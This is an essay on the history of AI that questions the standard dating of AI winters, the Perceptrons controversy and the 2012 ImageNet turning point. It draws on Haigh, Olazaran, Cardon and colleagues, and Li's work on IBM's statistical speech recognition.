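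One of Lighthill's technical objections was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at every step, looking six steps ahead means checking a million sequences, and a computer ten times faster can look only one step further. He highly praised one project in the bridge category, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, but added that "one swallow does not make a summer". SHRDLU answered typed English questions about a simulated table of toy blocks.

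Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's papers and found that the council had steered this apparently independent review from the start. Agar also traces the criticisms to a principle that Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh says more bluntly that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important British centre for AI. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also describes quite a strong steer, but leaves open how much it influenced Lighthill. The council's steering and Lighthill's own principle could both explain the criticisms, since a council that wanted a particular answer might well choose a reviewer who already leaned that way. Either way, a report written with one controversial laboratory in mind is weak evidence about the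 health of AI in general.

Its effects in Britain were serious but uneven. Geoffrey Hinton, later a leader of deep learning, finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in the aftermath and could not find a job, according to Galanos. Agar quotes a 1982 letter in which Lighthill maintained that the reorganisation after his report "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but in the same year two Cambridge academics advised the council to give Edinburgh a significant upgrade in staff and facilities. Their advice suggests that the group had survived but was short of resources.

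Haigh thinks it is unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one British laboratory caused an international collapse. In the United States, ARPA had funded well-connected groups without holding formal competitions or asking for specific results. Then, during the Vietnam era, Congress grew worried about military power over universities and restricted the agency to research with a direct military purpose. Haigh dates this law to 1973, while others point to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969. Because the restriction covered all of ARPA's research, cuts that resulted from it would not show that the agency had lost faith in AI.

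Moravec's recollections describe a loss of faith. He told Crevier that researchers who had promised ARPA too much felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. He said some people at the agency decided to teach them a lesson by cutting two-million-dollar-a-year contracts "to almost nothing". Garvey puts this account at the centre of the story. It describes how a few large contracts ended, and Moravec gave it long afterwards.

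### Rising membership in the 1970s

Haigh tests whether AI had a winter in the 1970s by looking at the membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it, so growth was slightly faster during the supposed winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, or under 5% a year. Over that period, the share of ACM members who belonged to SIGART rose from roughly one in forty to one in eleven.

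His other source is Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English texts. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled only once, for a few years in the mid-1960s, during the field's supposed golden age. It recovered by 1970 and rose steadily until 1980. The related terms "cybernetics" and "automata" declined sharply over the 1970s.

There were other signs of growth. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference of 1977. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's next column in Communications of the ACM, identifies seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977 and notes that the ACM's model curriculum recommended an undergraduate elective in AI in 1978. AI researchers founded the AAAI in 1979.

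Some of this growth had little to do with AI. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 ten years later, an increase of about 20% a year. SIGART grew only a little faster. A larger pool of computer scientists would have included more people curious about AI even if the research had been going badly. The large rise in SIGART's share of ACM membership partly answers this objection. Word counts are weaker evidence because they include hostile uses. Haigh mentions a series of books from these years that challenged the feasibility of AI, and each of them would have raised the count.

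### Did the money fall?

Haigh's SIGART membership figures measure interest in AI, so they cannot completely refute the story of a 1970s winter, which is mainly about funding. He accepts that any slowdown in defence funding hurt the elite laboratories most, and he suggests that this explains how the story took hold. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so people may have come to remember those researchers' bad years as bad years for the whole field.

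The 1984 panel included Ron Ohlander of DARPA, as ARPA was by then called. When an audience member asked about the agency's speech understanding programme, which had run in the first half of the 1970s and ended in severe cuts, Ohlander replied that it had lost out to newer projects, but that "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact". He had not been there at the time and was repeating what colleagues had told him. His answer is also compatible with a fall in funding after inflation. American prices rose by about two-thirds between 1974 and 1980, so a budget that stayed the same in dollars would have lost about 40% of its value.

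The memories of researchers at the elite laboratories and the figures showing growth in membership could both be accurate. Suppose three laboratories each lost $1 million a year while thirty universities each gained $100,000. Total funding would not change, but people at the three laboratories would remember a disaster, while most people in the field would remember expansion.

Yearly figures for AI spending by ARPA, the National Science Foundation and the British research council from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s could settle whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s. The figures would have to be adjusted for inflation and list the large laboratories separately. They would also need a fixed definition of AI, because ARPA classed its speech recognition programme as AI in the 1970s while IBM did not use the label for its own. A sharp fall in the total would support the standard story, while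 a fall confined to a few laboratories would support Haigh. Haigh, Garvey and Senator do not provide such figures. Until someone does, the best-supported description of the 1970s is that the field grew while some of its most prominent groups lost funding.

### The expert systems bust

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote rules for what to conclude or do under certain conditions. A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to a case. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what to change. The best-known example was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers into plans for building them. Its first version had 480 rules. The company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

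Governments added to the enthusiasm. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher who co-founded three companies, toured American universities to present it as an economic threat. DARPA began the billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. By 1985, according to Senator, commercial investment in expert systems was about a billion dollars a year.

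The weak point of expert systems was maintenance. Companies had bought them to replace scarce experts, then had to hire other experts to maintain them. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, a number few firms could afford. Senator adds that many suppliers sold "shells", inference engines without any rules, although most of the cost lay in collecting the knowledge. Makers of expensive workstations designed for AI programs also lost their customers to cheaper general-purpose machines. DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards numerical supercomputers. *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, part of a British debate about Lighthill, quotes a July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline reporting "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the AI industry.

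McDermott's prediction about names also came true. Galanos reports that a 1989 plan to extend Strategic Computing replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" among the programme's goals. Companies that had sold expert systems kept selling rule-based automation under the name "business logic".

Haigh's measures show a fall this time. He reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, dropped sharply and reached its lowest point around 1999. It did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in the Ngram data as at its peak, and still declining. Grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and young researchers. If the conference figures are a fair guide, the common end date of 1993 is too early, because attendance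 kept falling for about six more years.

The fall in attendance probably exaggerates the loss to research, however. The conferences of the mid-1980s had become trade shows, and Schank complained at the 1984 panel about a "show for all the venture capitalists". Attendance could fall a long way when salespeople and investors stayed away, even if no researcher left the field. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers, and in 1991 the ACM's model curriculum made AI and robotics a subject for all computer science students. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

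Expert systems declined more slowly than the word "bust" suggests. Senator counted titles at a conference that accepted only AI systems already in use. "Expert" appeared in six of 30 titles in 1989, eight of 21 in 1991 and five of 16 in 1994. In the same years, expert systems disappeared from the titles at the main AAAI research conference. Several of the leading suppliers lasted into the late 1990s or beyond. McDermott's worst case, in which every startup failed within five years, was too pessimistic, but he was right that money and attention would go elsewhere.

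Haigh's contrast between the 1970s and the 1990s is persuasive because he relies on much the same kind of evidence for both. Membership and word counts rose in the 1970s, while attendance and word counts fell in the 1990s. The weaknesses of these measures apply to both periods, but they are unlikely to explain such different results.

### Three booms, or no seasons at all

Writers in Japan often count booms instead of winters. Garvey takes this scheme from a 2015 book by the Japanese AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo and applies it to the United States. The first boom ran from the late 1950s into the 1960s, the second came in the 1980s, and the third began with the revival of neural networks. Counting booms lets a writer date the excitement without deciding how bad the years in between were. Garvey judges those years anyway, adding that every boom has ended in a bust and describing a winter in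 the 1970s.

Garvey's account of how the booms started is more original. Researchers won money in the late 1950s by promising what machines would soon do. After those promises failed, Feigenbaum revived American funding by warning that Japan would build such machines first. This explains well why governments funded AI, but government funding is a poor measure of how many people worked on it or how much they achieved. By Haigh's figures, interest in AI rose with only minor pauses until about 1986, fell until the end of the century and then recovered. That would make two long rises with one slump between them, and the first two Japanese booms would belong to the same rise.

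Galanos wants to drop the seasonal metaphor. "Winter" suggests that research lay dormant, but people continued their work under other names. Galanos is especially interested in the exchange between AI and the internet. Strategic Computing funded both networking and AI, and researchers later used the internet to collect the data needed for machine learning. When AI was out of fashion, attention and money often moved to networks, and more recently they have moved back. In this view, a winter is largely a change of vocabulary. Galanos proposes the term "eggspoontations" instead, from the image of a slow egg-and-spoon race surrounded by giant screens flashing pictures of the future.

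The objection to "dormant" is sound, and Haigh's own account of research carrying on under other labels supports it. But Galanos works from existing histories and has no new figures on funding or employment. Techniques can also continue through a break in funding. A graduate student who could not get a grant in 1992 had a real problem, whatever the research was called. "Slump" describes the years after 1987 better than "winter" does, because a slump can be worse in some places than in others and doesn't imply a regular cycle.

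## Did one book end neural network research in 1969?

In the usual history of neural networks, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron caused great excitement in 1958, but Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT then proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that such machines were useless. The book is said to have begun a neural network winter, in which research stopped until a new training method revived it in 1986. Versions of this story are still told. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026), from the magazine of the Indian Institute of Science, gives scientific rivalry as a key reason why AI took nearly half a century to show its power. Even if research did stop in 1969, a gap of 17 years explains only part of that half-century. Triple Ampersand (2020) describes a stronger version, in which the book led to about fifteen years without any AI research. That can't be right, since symbolic AI dominated the field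 in those years.

Minsky and Papert proved in their 1969 book that a certain kind of perceptron has serious limits. But the sociologist Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, found that two of the three main American neural network groups had left the field before the book came out.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Rosenblatt was a psychologist at Cornell who wanted to model the brain, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for the work. His best-known machine, the Mark I, had a "retina" of 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. Fixed, random connections ran from the sensors to 512 association units, with at most 40 sensors connected to each unit. The association units fed eight output units. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by a weight, added up the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Only these weights could change, and a small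 motor adjusted each one by turning a dial.

When the machine gave a wrong answer, it adjusted the weights. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights would sort the examples correctly, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections. The result was impressive, but it did not help with tasks that had no such setting.

Rosenblatt knew the perceptron had many limitations. It classed two shapes as alike if they covered much the same part of its retina, so it could not recognise that a square on the left and a square on the right were the same shape. In his 1962 book he listed fifteen open problems. He worried most about telling a figure from its background and recognising relations such as "inside" or "to the left of".

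### What Minsky and Papert proved

The usual example is exclusive-or, which requires a unit to fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose an output unit gives the inputs weights *a* and *b* and fires when the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so any weights that meet these conditions also make the unit fire when both inputs are on.

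An extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. In the network below, the hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output unit. Each input also sends 1 directly to the output unit, which has a threshold of 0.5.

| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
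| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

All of this was known before 1969. J.K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or in a 1961 review to show why single-layer networks needed more layers. Minsky and Papert also proved something slightly different. The hidden unit in the table plays the same role as one of Rosenblatt's association units, so a perceptron can compute exclusive-or if one association unit receives both inputs.

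Minsky and Papert wanted to know how much of the retina the association units would have to be connected to. They called the largest number of inputs to any association unit the "order" of the perceptron. Such a machine was meant to combine many small, local observations, so it was only interesting if the order stayed low. They proved that it could not stay low for parity, the task of determining whether the number of active points is odd or even, because at least one association unit has to be connected to every point on the retina. (With two points, parity is the same as exclusive-or.) For a retina the size of the Mark I's, that unit would need 400 connections, ten times the machine's limit.

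The order also grows without limit for connectedness, the task of deciding whether a figure is in one piece. Minsky and Papert gave a simple proof for perceptrons whose association units each receive input from only a small circle of the retina. The proof uses a long figure in two pieces. A change at its left end joins the pieces, and so does a different change at its right end, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. No association unit covers both ends. To classify the first three figures correctly, the output unit's total has to rise with each change. As in exclusive-or, both changes together raise the total further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected.

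Minsky and Papert added that ordinary computer programs could do both tasks easily. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't do them at a glance either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but it is of little use to an engineer who needs the right answer.

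### A guess about more layers

The theorems covered perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert wrote only a short passage on networks with more layers. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over, and they described confirming or rejecting "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" as an important research problem. They also allowed that someone might find a powerful learning theorem for such networks.

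Researchers already knew that networks with extra layers could represent more, but they did not know how to train them. A person chose the weights in the table above. When a network has to learn its weights and gives a wrong answer, the training procedure must determine whether the output unit's weights or the hidden unit's caused the error, and Rosenblatt's procedure could not do that.

*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter from a university course, shows how readers exaggerated these claims, turning "no known efficient learning algorithm" for multilayer networks in 1969 into "no learning algorithm exists". The chapter blames such misreadings for more than a decade of lost progress, but the delay had started earlier. The deep networks behind current AI show that Minsky and Papert's guess was wrong, though in 1969 it was a reasonable summary of nearly ten years of failed attempts.

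### Who had left by 1969

Olazaran interviewed 42 people, nearly all of them in 1989, including Minsky, Papert, several early neural network researchers and two former officials of the Office of Naval Research. He also corresponded with four others and used technical papers, conference proceedings and earlier published interviews. Rosenblatt and Block were dead, and he found almost nothing about Rosenblatt's own reaction to the book. His interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, during a revival of the field that gave many of them a reputation to defend. Their accounts are most convincing where papers from the 1960s support them, as they do on the difficulty of training networks with more layers.

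The campaign against perceptrons was well under way before 1969. Minsky and Rosenblatt, who had been at school together, argued at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Minsky published criticisms in 1961, and he and Papert began the project that became the book after Papert arrived at MIT in 1963. They thought connectionist projects were wasting money and effort, and Papert later admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research". Early researchers told Olazaran that the main arguments were having an effect by the mid-1960s.

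By then, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had built a network called Madaline and failed to train more than one of its layers. "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded," Widrow said. Around 1965 he turned to antennas and telephone equipment, where the training rule he had developed with Marcian Hoff worked very well. Modems later used the rule to correct for distortion on the line, so even cheap ones contained what Widrow described as a neural network with one neuron.

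The Stanford Research Institute group, which had built a network called Minos, ran into the same problem as its money was running out. It hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's former students, to teach it the programming language of symbolic AI, and won ARPA money for a mobile robot called Shakey. Minsky told Olazaran that this change was a good example of the crisis in neural networks. Only Rosenblatt's group was still working on perceptrons when the book appeared. Rosenblatt was planning one called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak.

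Neural network research also continued after 1969. Researchers in the 1970s included Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw in Europe; Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan; and Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States. Most of this work moved closer to neuroscience and psychology, and other relevant research continued under the name of pattern recognition. Lighthill's 1973 report gave computer models of the brain as much attention as symbolic AI. Neural network research did largely disappear from the leading American AI laboratories.

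### Mathematics, money, computers and a death

The best-supported explanation for the decline is that researchers had no way to train several layers. This problem affected all three groups, papers from 1961 to 1965 record it, and Widrow gave it as his reason for leaving. The theorems of 1969 came too late to explain his decision, although earlier versions of Minsky's arguments may well have discouraged people.

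Money mattered most for Rosenblatt. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that his office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. He said Rosenblatt had been failing to attract larger sums since well before the book came out, because he did not promise practical applications. A Cornell colleague blamed the Mansfield Amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants, but it cannot explain a decline that began in the mid-1960s. Marshall Yovits, who had handled the Navy's early support, doubted that more money would have helped, because he thought a larger machine would have been pointless. The lack of funding is hard to separate from the mathematical problem, because sponsors had less reason to pay for bigger perceptrons while nobody could train better ones.

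Minsky and Papert disagreed about whether computers in 1970 were powerful enough to run the networks of the revival. Papert wrote in 1988 that researchers could have run them "in 1970 with ease", because the experiments were so small. Minsky told Olazaran that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. They may both have been partly right. A network needs only a few weights to compute exclusive-or, so weak computers do not explain why nobody found a training method. But they would have limited what anyone could do with it.

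Rosenblatt died in a boating accident on Chesapeake Bay on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday. Neural network research lost its most determined advocate, but most American researchers had already left the field. For *perceptron*, Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) made poems out of obituaries, press reports and technical writings, and interviewed people who had known him. They add a good deal about his life, including his part in protests against the Vietnam War and his experiments injecting rats with brain extracts from trained rats. They also note that he left little of his voice in the archives, so we still know his side of the argument mainly from what he published.

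### Backpropagation before 1986

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation, the training method with which the story usually ends. The error at the output is the difference between the network's answer and the right one. Backpropagation works backwards from there and calculates how much a small change in each hidden unit's signal would alter the error. Each weight can then move slightly in the direction that reduces it. This requires units whose outputs change smoothly. If a unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, a small change in a weight usually leaves it the same, so there is no way to tell whether the change would help.

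Engineers already had methods similar to backpropagation for controlling machines. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who developed it for neural networks, thought one could credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin with inventing it in the late 1950s. Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho published a related procedure in 1969, the same year as *Perceptrons*.

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, wanted to use the idea in neural networks. He told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and that Minsky found it unpromising. His thesis committee thought a simplified version was not enough for a doctorate, so in his 1974 thesis he applied the method to political forecasting instead. This account comes from Werbos, who had an obvious interest in claiming priority. But Minsky himself brought up the idea when Olazaran interviewed him, though he needed help remembering the name. He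 called it "certainly trivial" and said he had not considered it practical.

Backpropagation had therefore been invented before it caught on in 1986. The revival had also begun by then. The physicist John Hopfield had drawn attention to neural networks in 1982 with a model based on statistical physics. In 1985 David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published the Boltzmann machine, which Olazaran considers the first successful solution to the problem of training several layers. Papert denied that backpropagation had caused the revival at all. Olazaran's description of it as the "last push" seems fairer, because backpropagation gave a growing group of researchers a method they could use on many problems.

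### How 1969 became the date

In his 1996 article *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran calls the familiar story an "official history", meaning the version of a dispute that the winning side establishes as fact.

His argument starts with how differently researchers in the 1960s read the same results. Minsky and Papert treated the limits of the simple perceptron as a case against the whole approach. Block saw the simple perceptron as only "a temporary handhold" on the way to more complicated networks. Widrow thought Minsky and Papert had defined perceptrons so narrowly that the proofs hardly applied to what he had been building.

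Symbolic AI researchers then gained the money, computers and students, and their interpretation prevailed. According to Olazaran, that interpretation also helped justify this distribution of resources, since people could see symbolic AI as the only serious option. In 1976, few neural network researchers were left in AI to object when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach.

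When neural networks returned in the 1980s, people rewrote the history. In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those". In 1988 Papert complained that AI had wrongly used the book as proof against neural networks in general, and said that more than half of it was favourable to perceptrons. He also retold the affair as a version of Snow White in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. In his version, an artificial sister is jealous of her natural sister and wants to keep Lord DARPA's money for herself, so she sends Minsky and Papert to kill the natural one with the book.

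Olazaran shows convincingly that the theorems did not force anyone to abandon neural networks. But he goes too far when he insists that one side's technical superiority can only result from a dispute over how to read the evidence, and can never cause the dispute to end. Some of what his own witnesses told him contradicts this. Widrow's group left because it could not train its networks while its antennas worked, not because it had lost an argument about the evidence.

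The rewritten history kept 1969 as the turning point, but supporters of neural networks could now treat the book as an injustice, where supporters of symbolic AI had treated it as a refutation. Both versions overstate the book's influence, because researchers had already left the field before it appeared. Its publication date was also much easier to remember than the gradual loss of interest at two Californian laboratories around 1965.

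## Did modern AI begin in 2012?

Many writers date the current era of AI to October 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto presented a deep neural network that had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by about ten percentage points.

The date fits computer vision well, because most contestants in the ImageNet competition switched to deep networks within a year. It fits AI as a whole less well. Language researchers had largely turned from hand-written rules to learning from data by the 1990s, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017.

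### The contest and how one witness remembered it

ImageNet contains over 14 million photographs, which people labelled using more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, its organisers ran a yearly contest on about 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses about each test image, and the image counted as an error if all five were wrong. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%.

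*Neurons spike back*, a history of neural networks by the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), opens with a computer vision researcher's account of the 2012 contest. They interviewed the researcher, whom they do not name, in March 2018, more than five years after the contest. The table compares his figures with ImageNet's official results.

| | Official results | Remembered in 2018 |
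|---|---|---|
| Toronto's error rate | 15.3% or 16.4% | 17% |
| Best other team | 26.2% | 27.03% |
| Next team | 27.0% | 27.18% |
| Next team | 27.1% | 27.68% |
| Toronto's lead | 10.9 or 9.8 points | 10 points |
| Adjustable weights in the network | 60 million | 100 million |

The Toronto team has two official error rates because it entered twice, once with only the supplied training images (16.4%) and once with extra ones (15.3%). The interviewee gave some error rates to two decimal places, and every rate he recalled was slightly too high, but he was right about the size of the lead.

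His description of the scene is harder to check. He said that Krizhevsky announced the result to a packed room and that the leading figures of computer vision protested that it was impossible. ImageNet (2012) posted a programme that lists an overview of the results at 15:30 and the Toronto talk at 17:05, so the audience had probably seen the scores an hour and a half before the talk. The argument he described could have taken place in the half hour set aside for discussion afterwards.

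In his account, Fei-Fei Li, who had started ImageNet, asked Yann LeCun whether these models were really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun answered that they were "exactly the same" and had won all the competitions.

He was right about the basic design. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of a picture, so it can detect a shape wherever it appears. Rosenblatt's perceptron could not recognize a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape. LeCun had used convolution in the late 1980s to read handwritten postcodes, and the Toronto network had five convolutional layers. But the Toronto network also had newer features, including a type of unit that trained faster, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. The contest also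 supplied about 130 times as many examples as LeCun's postcode collection, which had 9,298 digits.

The losing teams had used machine learning too. The Tokyo team, which came second, and the Oxford team, which finished behind it, measured each picture's textures, colours and edges by methods that specialists had designed, then trained a classifier on the measurements. The Toronto network started from raw pixel values and learned what to measure. Symbolic AI was not competing, so the result was not a defeat for it. The Toronto network made redundant the measurement methods that vision specialists had still designed by hand, and the interviewee said that about ten years of their fine-tuning had been "more or less thrown out the window".

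### Were neural networks ahead in the 1990s?

Cardon and colleagues also tried to date the change by counting. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of scientific publications, for vocabulary typical of symbolic AI and of neural network research. Terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog" produced a symbolic collection of 65,522 papers, while terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning" produced a neural network collection of 106,278. They charted the ratio between the publications cited in each collection from 1935 to 2005, adjusted for the size of the database. Neural networks led at first, symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks led again from the mid-1990s. By this measure, the change came more than fifteen years before the ImageNet contest.

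The same study describes 1995 to 2007 as a terrible time for neural network researchers. Institutions very rarely supported them, and conferences refused their papers. The interviewee recalled that when LeCun came to his laboratory as a guest professor, nobody wanted to eat with him.

The main rival to neural networks was the support vector machine, a method introduced in 1992 that worked very well on small datasets. Part of its appeal was mathematical. If each possible setting of a program is a point on a landscape, with its error as the height, then training means walking downhill. A support vector machine's landscape is convex, with a single valley, so training always reaches the lowest point. A neural network's landscape can have many valleys, and critics repeatedly objected that training may stop in a poor one. In 2007, after the main conference had refused their papers, neural network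 researchers drove participants to a Vancouver hotel for their own meeting, where LeCun argued that the field was suffering from "convexitis". It turned out that a network with enough training data could do well without finding the lowest point.

Two things could explain why neural networks led in citations while their supporters were outcasts. First, Web of Science covers engineering and the natural sciences, where people could apply neural networks without the approval of machine learning conferences. Second, the chart apparently counts citations by the year of the cited work rather than the citing paper, since it starts in 1935, long before most of the search terms existed. If so, a 2016 deep learning paper that cites a neural network paper from 1997 adds to the total for 1997, and the boom after 2012 could have helped produce the lead in the 1990s. Cardon and colleagues describe the field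 of the mid-1990s as already marching "under the banner of deep learning", although they also say that Hinton coined the term in 2006.

The result also depends on the keywords, which Cardon and colleagues print in full. Both lists omit support vector machines, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models, and so leave out much of the machine learning of the 1990s. Suppose, as an invented example, that a year's literature has 30 papers on neural networks, 20 on symbolic methods, 25 on Bayesian networks and 25 on support vector machines. The two lists would put neural networks ahead by 30 to 20. Classing Bayesian networks as symbolic, because people specify what each part of them stands for, would put symbolic AI ahead by 45 to 30. If Bayesian networks and support vector machines were instead counted as a third group, statistical methods, that group would be the largest, with 50 papers.

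Some of the chosen words also favour one side or one period. "Minimax" is a term in statistics as well as in game-playing programs, so it probably adds unrelated papers to the symbolic side. "Lisp", "Prolog" and "expert system" are 1980s terms, and searching for them would miss rule-based programs that companies had renamed "business logic".

For a separate map, Cardon and colleagues took 27,656 papers that mention "artificial intelligence" and linked the 100 most cited authors whenever papers cited them together. A computer program split the map into two groups, one with Hinton, LeCun and Rumelhart and the other with McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon. The first group also contains Vladimir Vapnik, a creator of the support vector machine, and Leo Breiman, known for decision trees. The map puts their methods on the neural network side, whereas the keyword lists leave them out.

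The study is good evidence that writing on neural networks overtook writing on expert systems and logic programming, but weak evidence that neural networks led AI in the 1990s, because it doesn't compare them with the methods that were beating them. Adding a third collection, of papers on statistical methods, would test that directly.

### Statistical speech recognition at IBM

Xiaochang Li, who studies the history of media and computing at Stanford, looks for the origins of data-driven AI in speech recognition. Green (2026) summarises the argument in a review of Li's book *Divination Engines*. In 1971 ARPA began its speech understanding programme, whose systems relied on explicit rules about words, grammar and meaning. A group at IBM, started at about the same time and in relative isolation from that programme, eventually abandoned linguistic knowledge. The Max Planck Institute for the History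 of Science's description of Li's research project, *signal symbol measure model*, dates the IBM work from 1972 and gives its motto as "There's no data like more data".

IBM's main tool was the hidden Markov model, which combines how well a word fits the sound with how often it follows the previous word. If someone says "I want to leave", for example, the sound after "want" could be "to" or "two", and it might fit "two" slightly better.

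| Candidate | Fit to the sound | Chance of following "want" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| to | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| two | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

"To" is 24 times as probable, although the program has no rules of grammar and no representation of what "want" means. A real system multiplies such probabilities along whole sentences and chooses the most probable sequence. It estimates the probabilities by counting, which requires a great deal of text.

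In the 1970s, little text was machine-readable. Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM how IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents, which it had transcribed while defending an antitrust case. By 1984, its speech recognition system could handle a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. IBM had a commercial reason to accept this, since it wanted new uses for powerful mainframes. At IBM, the method came first and created a demand for data and computing power, whereas people often explain deep learning's success by saying that both became plentiful and researchers then found a use for them.

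The approach spread from speech to other language research through machine translation and new ways of testing. IBM built a statistical system for translating French, a language none of its researchers spoke. Then, from 1989 to 1994, defence-funded workshops brought speech and language researchers together. Their sponsors favoured common tasks, in which every group trained its program on the same data and was ranked by score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits this arrangement with encouraging the move from symbolic AI to machine learning. Li adds that statistical systems had an advantage under these rules because they were the easiest to test.

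Language researchers remember a revolution in their own field before 2012. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior academics said that statistical models displaced rules, and benchmarks spread, in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One recalled that the old measure of success had been "Oh my God it does that?" The ImageNet contest brought the common task format to large-scale image recognition, but the format was already more than twenty years old.

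Li's account explains why so much of AI now consists of predicting text. Neural networks have since replaced hidden Markov models, so the account doesn't establish technical continuity with ChatGPT. But researchers kept the same purpose, still wanted large amounts of data, and were still willing to do without linguistic theory.

### Pearl's probabilities and the pattern recognisers

Within AI, the change of the 1980s came from Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles. His Bayesian networks connect possible causes to observations and attach probabilities to the links. If a car won't start, for example, a flat battery and an empty tank both become more likely. If the headlights are also dim, a flat battery becomes more likely still and an empty tank less likely, even though the headlights don't depend on fuel. Ordinary if-then rules handled such reasoning badly because they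 offered no natural way to make an earlier conclusion, such as an empty tank, less likely. Some expert systems attached confidence levels to their conclusions but calculated those levels from arbitrary rules.

Pearl published his main book on probabilistic reasoning in 1988. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, says that leading researchers from both the logical and neural network camps adopted a probabilistic approach "within just a few years". He is not a neutral source, because his textbook, first published in 1995 with the subtitle *A Modern Approach*, helped bring about that change. One of its 27 chapters was on neural networks.

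Dating modern AI from 1988 emphasises reasoning under uncertainty, which fits the AI of the 1990s better than the AI of today. In Pearl's networks, people decide which causes and effects to include, and the program can show which of them led to its conclusion. Individual weights in a deep network have no such meaning. Pearl has dismissed current methods as "just fitting a curve to data", which suggests that he does not see them as a continuation of his work.

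The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek puts the origins of machine learning earlier still, in research on pattern recognition. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) reports that researchers were using the term "machine learning" by 1953. In 1955, Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen reported on teaching a computer to tell printed As from printed Os. The machine tried sequences of operations on the images and kept those that separated the two letters, without being given a definition of an ideal A. Early AI researchers, meanwhile, preferred problems such as chess.

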